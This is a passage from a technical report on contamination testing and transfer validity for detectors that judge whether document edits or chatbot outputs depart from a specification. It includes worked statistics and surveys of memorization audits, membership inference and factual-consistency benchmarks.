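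| Final collection | 3,000 | – | – | – |

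## Testing whether models have already seen the revision history

Language models may have trained on edits that survive in a public record. A detector that passes a test partly from memory will do worse on new documents, which are mostly what users want it for. How much this contamination raises its test score depends on what the training data contained.

### Four kinds of exposure

Suppose a company changes "Registered users may download their data" in its privacy policy to "Account holders may download their data", and describes the edit in its changelog as "Terminology only, same people covered".

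| The training data contained | What the model may know | How this could help a detector |
|---|---|---|
| The newer text | The current rule is about account holders | Hardly at all, since the current wording doesn't reveal what the edit did |
| Both versions | How each version defined its term, even if the test shows only the edited sentence | It could work out whether both terms cover the same people |
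| The note | The company called the edit "terminology only" | It could answer "cosmetic" without comparing the texts |
| The finished test set | The edit has the label "cosmetic" | It could repeat the label |

Remembering a note can also lower a score. For example, a detector that relied on the "Editorial" type of the disputed deletion from RFC 8713 would miss a material change.

### How histories get into training data

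Some training sets consist entirely of edits. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, describe CommitPack, 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. Each item contains a file before the commit, the same file afterwards and the commit message, so a model trained on it sees both versions and the note together. The researchers dropped commits that changed more than one file, to make sure that the messages were specific. A test-set builder would like such commits for the same reason, so the two collections may well overlap. (Learning from other people's commits is a legitimate way to get better at judging edits. It becomes contamination when the same commits are in the test.)

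Web crawls bring old versions of ordinary documents into training sets. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, then searched public training sets for similar documents. The RedPajama training set includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found in RedPajama matched versions from before 2023.

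Web crawls keep collecting old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. A model may therefore have seen several versions of the same article, and its official cut-off date is little help in working out which ones. Cheng and colleagues accepted a match even if up to 20% of the characters differed, so their count doesn't show that a model saw the text both before and after any particular one-word edit.

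Legal texts can also appear in training data. Yu and colleagues warn that the models they tested on RegTrack may have been trained on parts of the EU's public law database, which could have inflated the models' scores. The RegTrack labels were new at the time, but models trained since RegTrack's publication may have been trained on the labels too.

The best evidence about recent models comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real fixes to open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 had the real fix and 15 turns to draw out memorized details from each model. Another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't given the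 answer away. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes.

The published examples point to different exposures:

- GPT-5.2 produced a condition that a fix had added, which it could have learned from the newer code alone.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix had removed, so it must have seen the older code.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the problem description and a line of code from before and after the fix.
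- GPT-5.2, while solving another task, recalled roughly which release had introduced a new option. The task description didn't mention the option, but the tests required it. OpenAI concludes that the model knew the release notes.

The last example is the most worrying for a test of detectors, because release notes often contain the kind of information that builders use as weak labels. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. The tasks also require working code rather than a judgment about meaning, so the audit can't show how much a detector would gain from memorization.

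### Comparing older and newer edits

The simplest test compares a detector's accuracy on edits from before and after its model's training cut-off:

1. Find the cut-off date that the developer gives for the model.
2. Leave out edits from the months around that date, since the model may have seen only some of them.
3. Choose older and newer edits with the same mix of document types, lengths and labels.
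4. Run the detector on both groups with the same prompt and settings.

Suppose a detector gets 352 of 400 older edits right (88%) and 122 of 150 newer ones (81%). The 95% interval for the gap is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of edits. The gap is about 7 points and the interval runs from about 0 to 14. The detector may owe a good deal to memory or nothing at all. Measuring the gap to within 3 points would take about 1,100 edits in each group.

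Even a precisely measured gap could have another cause, because the newer edits may be harder. They may concern unfamiliar subjects, for example, or come from authors who haven't had time to correct their slips. One check is to run a second detector built on a model too old to have seen either group. If it scores 84% on the older edits and 79% on the newer ones, difficulty probably explains about 5 of the 7 points.

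That leaves 2 points attributable to memory. The interval around this estimate would run from roughly −8 to 12 if the two detectors' errors were independent, but it would probably be somewhat narrower because both judge the same edits. With samples of this size, the comparison could reveal severe contamination but could not rule out a moderate amount.

### Asking the model what it remembers

Several other tests check directly for memorization and work with models that return only text. All of them need edits from after the training cut-off as a control, because models can often guess the right answer without having seen the edit.

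#### Which version is newer?

The builder removes dates and version numbers, shows the model both versions in random order and asks which is newer. Guessing would be right half the time, but the content of many edits shows which version came later. Editors correct "mininium" to "minimum", not the reverse, and a lawyer would know that "EU ETS" is a later term than "Community scheme". If the model is right on 75% of the older edits and 70% of those made after its training cut-off, only the extra 5 points could come from memory. A higher score on the older edits suggests that the model has seen at least one of the versions, but doesn't show that it knows whether the edit was material.

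#### What did the note say?

The builder gives the model both versions and asks for the commit message, erratum or amendment note. The model could guess an answer like "fix typo" from the edit alone, so only details that the edit doesn't reveal should count. Suppose an edit shortens a time limit from 60 seconds to 30, and the model adds that a hospital had complained about the delay. If the real note mentions the hospital, the model has almost certainly seen the note or a discussion of it.

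Asking the model to recall the note attached to a revision is probably the most useful direct test, since the note may contain the label. A failure to recall it is weaker evidence than a success, because a different question might have worked. OpenAI let GPT-5 change its approach after each answer for that reason.

Another check uses edits whose notes disagree with their gold labels. If a detector's answers match the wrong note on 60% of those from before the cut-off but only 35% of those from after it, the detector may have memorized the notes. Such edits are uncommon, so the builder will need a large collection.

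#### How does the old version continue?

A model that has memorised a superseded text may be able to complete it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the first half of a passage and collect continuations, usually 50. They then measure how much of the real ending each continuation reproduces in runs of several words. The highest of these measurements can serve as the passage's score.

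To test an edit, the tester should show the model the passage up to the changed words and ask it to continue. Suppose a university's old rules said that appeals "go to the Committee on Academic Standing", and the new rules send them to the dean. A model that names the committee has probably seen the old rules, unless many universities have a committee of that name.

Hallinan and colleagues used Wikipedia to test their method for detecting training data. They report the AUROC, the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.83 when the two groups were different articles from different periods, but 0.55 when they were old and new versions of the same articles. The higher score apparently reflected differences in subject or date more than memorization.

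That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Instruct hardly fell, from 0.65 to 0.64. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers had to assume that its models had seen the 2016 versions but not the 2024 ones. But GPT-4o may have trained on 2023 versions that were nearly identical to the 2024 ones, which would make the two groups hard to separate even if GPT-4o had memorized the articles well.

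#### Do new names and numbers lower the score?

The builder can also replace names and numbers consistently in both versions, which keeps the label the same but makes the text harder to recognise. An erratum that changes a DHCP option from 51 to 53 might become a correction from 71 to 74 in an invented protocol. If accuracy falls from 88% to 82% on older edits and from 81% to 79% on newer ones, the replacement itself seems to lower accuracy by about 2 points, and memory may account for the other 4 points of the drop on older edits.

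The replacements have to preserve every relation that matters. If a limit appears as "30 days" in one section and "one month" in another, changing only the number creates a contradiction and may change the edit's label.

### What a model's probabilities reveal

Membership inference is a way to estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, using the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, so the simplest method classifies a text as seen if its words are unusually probable. Other methods correct for how predictable the text would be to any model, or use only its least probable words.

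These methods have performed poorly. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on models whose training data is public. AUROC stayed below 0.6 except on computer code, where it reached about 0.7. Most models are trained on each text only about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts in it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

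The best result on Wikipedia for the largest model was 0.579 when the seen and unseen articles came from the same period. It rose to 0.796 when the unseen articles dated from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the seen ones. The model was the same in both tests, so the later date of the unseen articles must account for the improvement.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested simple classifiers that used only the texts or captions, without access to the model. These classifiers beat the best published results on eight published test sets. On one Wikipedia set, such a classifier identified 94.7% of the seen texts while wrongly labeling 5% of the unseen ones as seen, compared with 43.2% identified by the best membership inference method.

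Texts written only a month apart can differ in vocabulary. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either of two telltale terms, one of which was "GPT-4". A builder who compares older and newer edits should therefore train a simple word classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds easily, the groups differ in more than whether the model has seen them. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) includes a similar check on its own data.

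#### Two versions of one sentence

A model will usually assign a higher probability to the better-written of two versions, whether or not it has seen that version. Comparing the probabilities of the old and new versions therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model has seen the revision, even though both versions have the same subject.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured this effect with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. He took sentences from six novels, counted their exact copies in the main training set, and replaced one word in 92 of them with a near-synonym, so that the altered sentences did not occur in the data. The models gave the original a higher probability in at least 92% of pairs, and the preference was equally strong, within noise, for sentences with one copy and those with hundreds. The models seem to have been responding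 to the novelists' choice of words. An editor who improves a clumsy sentence would produce the same signal.

Nik Khah also compared how predictable the same 747 sentences were to two families of models trained on different data. A sentence was slightly more predictable to the family whose training data contained it more often, but exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. Strong signs of memorization appeared only above roughly a thousand copies. Few company policies exist in that many copies, though some software licences do. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorize more.

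#### Later replies

Combining results from many documents may work better, and Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the methods succeed when used this way. That would suit a builder who wants to know whether a whole repository was in the training data. The builder would still need comparable texts that the model hasn't seen, which are hard to find for a public history. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also requires the suspected and unseen texts to come from the same distribution, after finding that one popular method separated texts by when they were written rather than by whether the model had trained on them.

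Other methods use more compute because they train extra models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this for models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attacks did better than chance, but AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, which is too low to decide which individual edits to remove from a test set.

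Perhaps the tests should check whether the training data included a near-copy of a document, since a policy with one comma moved would help the model just as much as the exact text. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tests are still unreliable when near-copies count as seen, because someone who plants suitable texts in the training data can push the results well below chance.

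A controlled experiment would avoid most of these difficulties. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats one stage of OLMo 2's training with about 0.2% of the data replaced by copies of chosen documents, and compares the result with a run without them. The same design could measure how much each kind of exposure helps a detector. One run would include only the newer texts, another both versions, a third both versions and the notes, and the last the labelled test set. No one seems to have done this experiment for edits, and it would require several training runs.

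### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost in realism | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh edits | Exposure to the newer text, the note and the labels, though the model may know the old text | Few edits, often from a few busy sources | The set goes stale when a new model trains on it |
| Private histories | All four exposures | One organisation's documents may not resemble anyone else's | Outsiders can't check the texts or the labels |
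| Withheld labels | Exposure to the finished test set only | None | Everyone depends on whoever does the scoring |
| Disguised text | Easy recognition of texts and notes | Odd names and numbers may make edits harder or easier | Low, if the builder publishes the replacements |

Fresh edits are the best choice for a one-off comparison of detectors. The builder should record when each edit became public, because some appear as drafts months before their official date. A benchmark meant to last several years needs someone to keep collecting and labelling new edits, so scores from different years will come from different tests.

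Private revision histories suit a company that wants a detector for its own policies. The company has to make sure the model's provider won't train on the texts it submits, or submitting them for one test will contaminate later tests.

Withholding labels is easy but does nothing about public notes. If the scorer allows unlimited attempts, a developer can also gradually recover the labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Reporting only rounded scores and limiting attempts make this harder.

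If the labels are public, OpenAI recommends posting the files behind a password and including a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and remove them from their training data. Both measures work only if other people are careful. A canary string in the test set also doesn't help developers find copies of the same edits in the original repository.

Replacing a contaminated test can introduce other faults. After its audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later audited that set and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The labels of a new test set need the same checks as those of the old one.

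A builder can also combine two of the remedies by dividing the documents at random, publishing the labels for one half and withholding them for the other. Both halves contain edits of similar age and difficulty, so comparing a model's scores on them avoids the main weakness of the date test. If a new model does clearly better on the published half, it has probably learned the labels. Equal scores wouldn't rule out contamination, because the model may have seen the original texts and notes for both halves.

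## Whether results on human revisions carry over to model outputs

A company that wants to check its chatbot's answers against a policy may have many labelled policy edits but no labelled answers. If it chooses a detector by its score on the edits, it assumes that a detector that can tell material edits from cosmetic ones can also judge whether a model's output departs from its specification. The test set's transfer validity is the extent to which this assumption holds. Lan and colleagues find that methods for classifying edits often depend on one set of labels and generalise poorly to other kinds of document, and going from policy edits to chatbot answers is a larger change than going from one kind of document to another.

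### How an output differs from an edit

Suppose an airline gives its chatbot this rule:

> When customers ask about cancelling, tell them that it is free within 24 hours of booking, unless the flight leaves within seven days.

| Second text | Relation to the rule | Departs from it? |
|---|---|---|
| "If a customer asks about cancelling, say that there is no charge for 24 hours after booking unless departure is within seven days." | Cosmetic edit | No |
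| "When customers ask about cancelling, tell them that it is free within 24 hours of booking." | Material edit | Yes |
| "You booked an hour ago, so you can still get all your money back", to someone flying in three months | Answer | No |
| The same sentence, to someone flying on Friday | Answer | Yes |

The two answers are identical and share almost no wording with the rule, but only one complies with it. Annotators can test an edit against any situation, whereas an answer is given in just one, so to judge it they need to know who asked and what the rule permits in that case.

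Some model outputs restate a specification instead of applying it, such as a help page drafted from a policy. A detector's results on human revisions probably carry over better to help pages than to answers that apply the policy, because a help page and a policy both contain general rules.

Omissions are harder to find in model outputs than in human revisions. A comparison program shows where an editor deleted an exception, but nothing marks an exception missing from a chatbot's answer. Answers normally leave out most of the specification, because no answer should recite every rule, so the detector first has to work out which rules the question called for.

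People usually edit a rule for a reason, and they often rewrite the sentence around the change. When a model gets a rule wrong, the error isn't deliberate, so it may fall where an editor would never make a change.

### Training on revisions

The best evidence for transfer comes from summaries, which restate an article much as a help page restates a policy. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on six collections of news summaries, most of them written by models, that people had checked against the articles. The detectors use natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The simpler detector scores each summary sentence by its best support in the article, then averages the scores. If three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, the summary gets 0.67.

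The comparison is between NLI models trained on different data. VitaminC contains claims that people wrote about factual revisions to Wikipedia, while MNLI is a general collection of sentence pairs. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for the two classes, so random guessing gives 50.

| Training data | Simple averaging | Trained scoring layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 70.9 | 73.0 |
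| VitaminC | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| Both | 72.1 | 74.4 |

A model trained on claims about human revisions therefore did about as well on generated summaries as one trained on MNLI. Training on revisions helped much more when the detector received the whole article and summary at once. In that setting, a detector trained on MNLI alone scored 56.4, and one trained on both collections scored 72.1. These models are small by current standards, but the results show that training on revisions can help a detector judge generated text. They don't show whether the detector that scores best on revisions will also score best on summaries.

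AlignScore (2023) is less informative on this point. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that AlignScore was trained on data from seven kinds of task, including fact verification, paraphrasing and summarisation, so its results can't show what revisions contributed. It also scores a text by finding the best support for each sentence and averaging the sentence scores.

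This way of scoring ignores omissions, because it examines only the sentences that the output contains. Removing the unsupported sentence from the three-sentence summary raises its score from 0.67 to 0.985, which is reasonable, but a help page that left out a cancellation fee wouldn't lose any points. Polytope, one of the six collections, counts omissions as errors, and only 6.6% of its summaries pass. The better of Laban and colleagues' two detectors had its lowest score there, 62.7. QuestEval scored 70.3, perhaps because it also generates questions from the article and looks for the answers in the summary.

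### Do the same detectors come out on top?

*TRUE* (2022) ran the same detectors on VitaminC and on several collections of model outputs, which makes it possible to compare rankings. Its measure is AUROC, multiplied by 100, for telling faulty texts from sound ones. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite ones. The table compares each ranking with the one on VitaminC. It covers eight detectors and excludes one that was trained on VitaminC.

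| Collection | Outputs | Tau, calculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Summaries | 0.79 |
| MNBM | Summaries | 0.71 |
| Q² | Dialogue | 0.57 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.50 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail articles | Summaries | 0.36 |
| QAGS, XSum articles | Summaries | 0.36 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | −0.25 |

The two best detectors on VitaminC also took the top two places on every other collection except BEGIN, where they came sixth and seventh. The other detectors' rankings varied much more. For example, the FactCC detector came last on VitaminC but third on the XSum part of QAGS, perhaps because it was trained on artificially altered summaries.

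BEGIN is unusual because its faulty answers share far fewer words with their source than its sound answers do. Counting shared words alone gave an AUROC of 86.4 on BEGIN. If a chatbot makes mistakes of that kind, a test set of edits would favour detectors that are more sophisticated than necessary.

These encouraging results are weaker evidence about edits than they seem. VitaminC pairs a claim with a sentence rather than an old version with a new one, so the comparison only partly tests whether results on edits carry over to model outputs. Both leading detectors were also built on an 11-billion-parameter model, and *TRUE* found that larger models generally did better, so a ranking may carry over simply because large models tend to do well across tasks. *TRUE* also defines a text as consistent if all its claims agree with the source, so the results don't show how well detectors catch omissions.

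### Changing the model that makes the mistakes

Detector rankings can change even from one model's outputs to another's. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) grouped summaries by the age of the system that wrote them and tested nine detectors on each group. On the oldest systems' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, QAFactEval came first with a balanced accuracy of 80.3. On summaries by the newest systems in the study, it came fifth with 61.6. QuestEval rose from last to third, although its score fell slightly.

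Tang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to subtler errors, since the old systems made obvious ones such as repetition. Even the newest systems in the study, such as BART and T5, are now old. The study compares one generation of models with another and includes no human edits. But if summaries by old models are a poor guide to summaries by newer ones, a test set of human edits is unlikely to give a lasting ranking for model outputs.

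The kind of text matters too. For every detector that needed a cut-off, the best cut-off was higher on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum, whose summaries follow the article's wording less closely. The four trained detectors that the study could compare fairly found a smaller share of the errors involving invented names and other noun phrases on XSum, by 12 to 33 percentage points.

Constructed errors introduce a different gap. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that the simple artificial errors researchers often used for training did not resemble the errors that models made on XSum. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, measured the effect of such a mismatch in code. They trained a detector on functions in which a program had swapped one variable for another,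 then tested it in three steps:

1. On new artificial bugs, it was almost perfect.
2. On real bugs from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%.
3. With a large amount of correct code added, so that bugs were as rare as in practice, precision was only 3%.

Moving from artificial to real bugs mainly made the detector miss more of them, while its precision became very poor because bugs are rare. A test set of natural edits avoids the first problem, and the formula for precision can correct for the second if the false-alarm rate stays the same. Neither addresses the difference between human mistakes and a model's.

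The remedy He and colleagues propose may help there. They trained bug detectors on many artificial bugs, then on a few hundred real ones among mostly correct code, and the detectors did far better in practice. Someone developing an edit detector could similarly train it on thousands of edits, then adapt it with a few hundred labelled model outputs.

### Removing the shared wording

LegDiff, a set of paired legal paragraphs, helps to isolate the effect of shared wording. The pairs are earlier and later versions of the same provisions in Russian legal codes, although *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the paragraphs as coming from different documents. For the main test, a language model reworded the passages that had the same meaning in both versions. There are 154 pairs, with 262 equivalent passages, 111 additions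 and 85 contradictions.

The team ran ten systems on the pairs before and after the rewording. The table gives a selection, with F1 averaged over the three kinds of passage. (The paper prints higher averages for GPT-5.2, but they don't match its scores for the separate kinds.)

| System | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 70.5 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 68.4 | 48.9 |
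| difflib, an ordinary comparison program | 66.7 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 43.6 | 34.0 |
| mmBERT encoder, trained | 25.1 | 21.8 |

With the original wording, the comparison program came third and nearly matched the best language models. After the rewording, it came ninth of ten, while the other nine systems stayed in the same order. A test set of lightly edited text can therefore rank language models sensibly and still badly overrate a method that depends on matching words.

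The language models' lower scores exaggerate how much meaning they missed, because a system had to mark nearly the same words as the annotator, with an overlap of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For equivalent passages, GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 96 to 53 after the rewording, but its F1 on the reworded passages was 93 when an overlap of 0.25 was enough. The model had mostly recognised the equivalents but divided them differently from the annotator. Contradictions were harder, with an F1 of 44 for the original wording and 30 after the rewording.

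LegDiff only partly resembles a comparison involving model outputs. It removes much of the shared wording, but it still compares one general rule with another, so nobody has to decide whether a rule applies to a particular case, such as a passenger who flies on Friday.

### Documents that models have edited

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied edits made by language models rather than people. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, with an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten round trips, or 20 instructions, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a small number of severe errors. Newer models may lose less.

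The original and the returned document are two versions of one text, as in a revision history, but nobody intended the differences. The team scored the damage with a separate program for each field. The recipe program, for instance, treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. General-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores (a correlation of 0.5). Some of that disagreement may come from the weights the team chose, such as 40% for a recipe's ingredients. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a generic detector would find a model's unintended changes.

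The study didn't apply the same measures to human edits, so it can't show how much of the problem is specific to models. Someone building a test set could find out by running the same detectors on human edits and on round trips in the same kind of document. It would be best to stop after one round trip, because after ten there may be too few undamaged documents left to measure false alarms. After one trip, the best models' documents scored between 94 and 97 out of 100.

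### Benchmarks of compliance

Researchers have begun to test whether models follow published rules for their behaviour, which is the task a detector is meant for. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automatically turns more than 100 statements from developers' guidelines into prompts, collects answers from 16 models by six developers, and has each developer's own model judge whether the answers comply. This fairly tests whether a developer's models are consistent with one another. The judgements are a risky reference for comparing detectors, though, because a detector built on the judging model would probably share its mistakes.

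Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For each rule they tested, they wrote four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. A language model judged the answers. Two other models judged the same answers and ranked the tested models in the same order, but one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the judge. Such a benchmark can probably show which of two chatbots complies more often, but it probably can't measure their compliance rates.

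Only 489 of the 1,003 obligations were ones that an assistant could obey or break in a single response, according to at least two of three models. The share was 68% even for AI developers' own specifications. A detector that must output "complies" or "departs" for every rule will therefore often have to choose when neither label applies. The prompts and answers from these benchmarks are still useful for a validation study if people supply the labels.

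### A validation study

A builder can measure transfer validity with a few hundred outputs:

1. **Collect outputs from real use.** Take them at random from several tasks, and keep the question and any facts that the model had. If departures are rare, sample more heavily where they seem likely and record the inclusion probabilities.
2. **Label them by hand.** As with edits, two people separately label each output, here as *complies*, *departs* or *undecided*, and check definitions elsewhere in the specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses similar labels, with "ambiguous" for cases in which the specification itself is unclear.
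3. **Record the kind of departure**, such as a wrong number, a weakened duty, an invented rule or an omission.
4. **Run the same detectors on the edits and the outputs**, with the same settings.

Suppose a builder does this with six detectors, 400 edits (half of them material) and 300 outputs, 120 of which depart from the specification.

| Detector | Edits: detected | Edits: false alarms | Edits: balanced accuracy | Outputs: detected | Outputs: false alarms | Outputs: balanced accuracy |
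|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 8% | 92.0 | 70% | 20% | 75.0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 90.0 | 75% | 15% | 80.0 |
| C | 88% | 14% | 87.0 | 65% | 25% | 70.0 |
| D | 84% | 14% | 85.0 | 70% | 25% | 72.5 |
| E | 74% | 20% | 77.0 | 60% | 30% | 65.0 |
| F | 62% | 24% | 69.0 | 55% | 40% | 57.5 |

#### Rankings

Six detectors form 15 pairs. A and B swap ranks on the model outputs, as do C and D, while the other 13 pairs keep their order. Kendall's tau is therefore (13 − 2) ÷ 15, or 0.73.

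With only six detectors, a tau of 0.73 does not reach significance at the usual 0.05 level. Six detectors can finish in 720 orders, of which 20 reverse at most two pairs. Another 20 reverse at least 13 pairs, which would be equally strong evidence of a negative relation. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 40 ÷ 720, or about 0.056.

Testing more detectors helps more than reporting more decimal places. The two LegDiff rankings also have a tau of 0.73, but with ten systems the p-value is about 0.002. That p-value assumes the systems are unrelated, but several are versions of the same model. Tau also doesn't show which systems changed rank. In the invented study, two pairs of neighbours swapped places, while in LegDiff a single program fell six places. A builder should therefore always check which pairs reversed.

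The scores also have sampling error. B leads A by 5 points on the outputs, but the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points if their errors are independent, so the lead could be due to chance. A's 2-point lead on the edits could be too. The study gives no good reason to prefer either one.

#### Error types

A's detection rate fell from 92% on the edits to 70% on the outputs. The kinds of departure help to explain why:

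| Kind of departure | Edits | Detected by A | Outputs | Detected by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered content | 180 | 171 (95%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Omission | 20 | 13 (65%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Total | 200 | 184 (92%) | 120 | 84 (70%) |

Half of the faulty outputs are omissions, compared with a tenth of the material edits. If A had kept its detection rate for each kind, it would have caught 80% of the faulty outputs (the average of 95% and 65%). The different mix therefore explains 12 points of the drop, which reweighting the edits could have predicted. The other 10 points arise because A is worse at finding the same kinds of departure in outputs, and reweighting the edits cannot correct for that. This split is rough because the edits include only 20 omissions.

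#### Cut-offs

A detector can rank model outputs well and still have the wrong cut-off for them. Suppose it flags any pair with a similarity score below 80. Cosmetic edits typically score 90, but correct answers score 60 because they share little wording with the rule, so the detector flags nearly all of them. If faulty answers score 40, a cut-off of 50 would work well. The builder should compare AUROC on the human revisions and the model outputs, since it doesn't depend on the cut-off, then choose a new cut-off on half of the outputs and test it on the other half, keeping outputs from the same conversation in the same half.

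### Which uses survive partial transfer

Given these results, a builder can still use edits to screen out weak detectors. F scores lowest on both sets and not far above guessing on the model outputs. But the passing score should be low, because a strict screen based on VitaminC would have rejected FactCC, which did fairly well on some summaries. It also makes sense to screen on several kinds of edit, including long cosmetic rewrites, so that a program like difflib can't pass by matching words.

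Edits are also useful for finding particular weaknesses in a detector. A detector that misses a change from MUST to SHOULD when every other word is the same will probably miss it in a freely worded help page too. The change is much easier to catch in a nearly identical sentence, though, so a detector that catches it there may still miss it in the help page.

Choosing between the leading detectors and setting a cut-off both require labelled outputs. An error rate measured on edits is also not a reliable estimate of the rate on outputs. In this example, a company told that detector A misses 8% of departures would expect it to miss 8 of every 100 faulty answers, but it misses 30. The study's 120 faulty outputs give a 95% interval of 22% to 39% for that miss rate, which is wide but is based on model outputs rather than human edits.

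Even that figure applies only to the chatbot and the tasks in the sample. When the company replaces the model behind its chatbot, it will need to label a new sample, because the new model may make subtler mistakes, as Tang and colleagues found with newer summarising systems.
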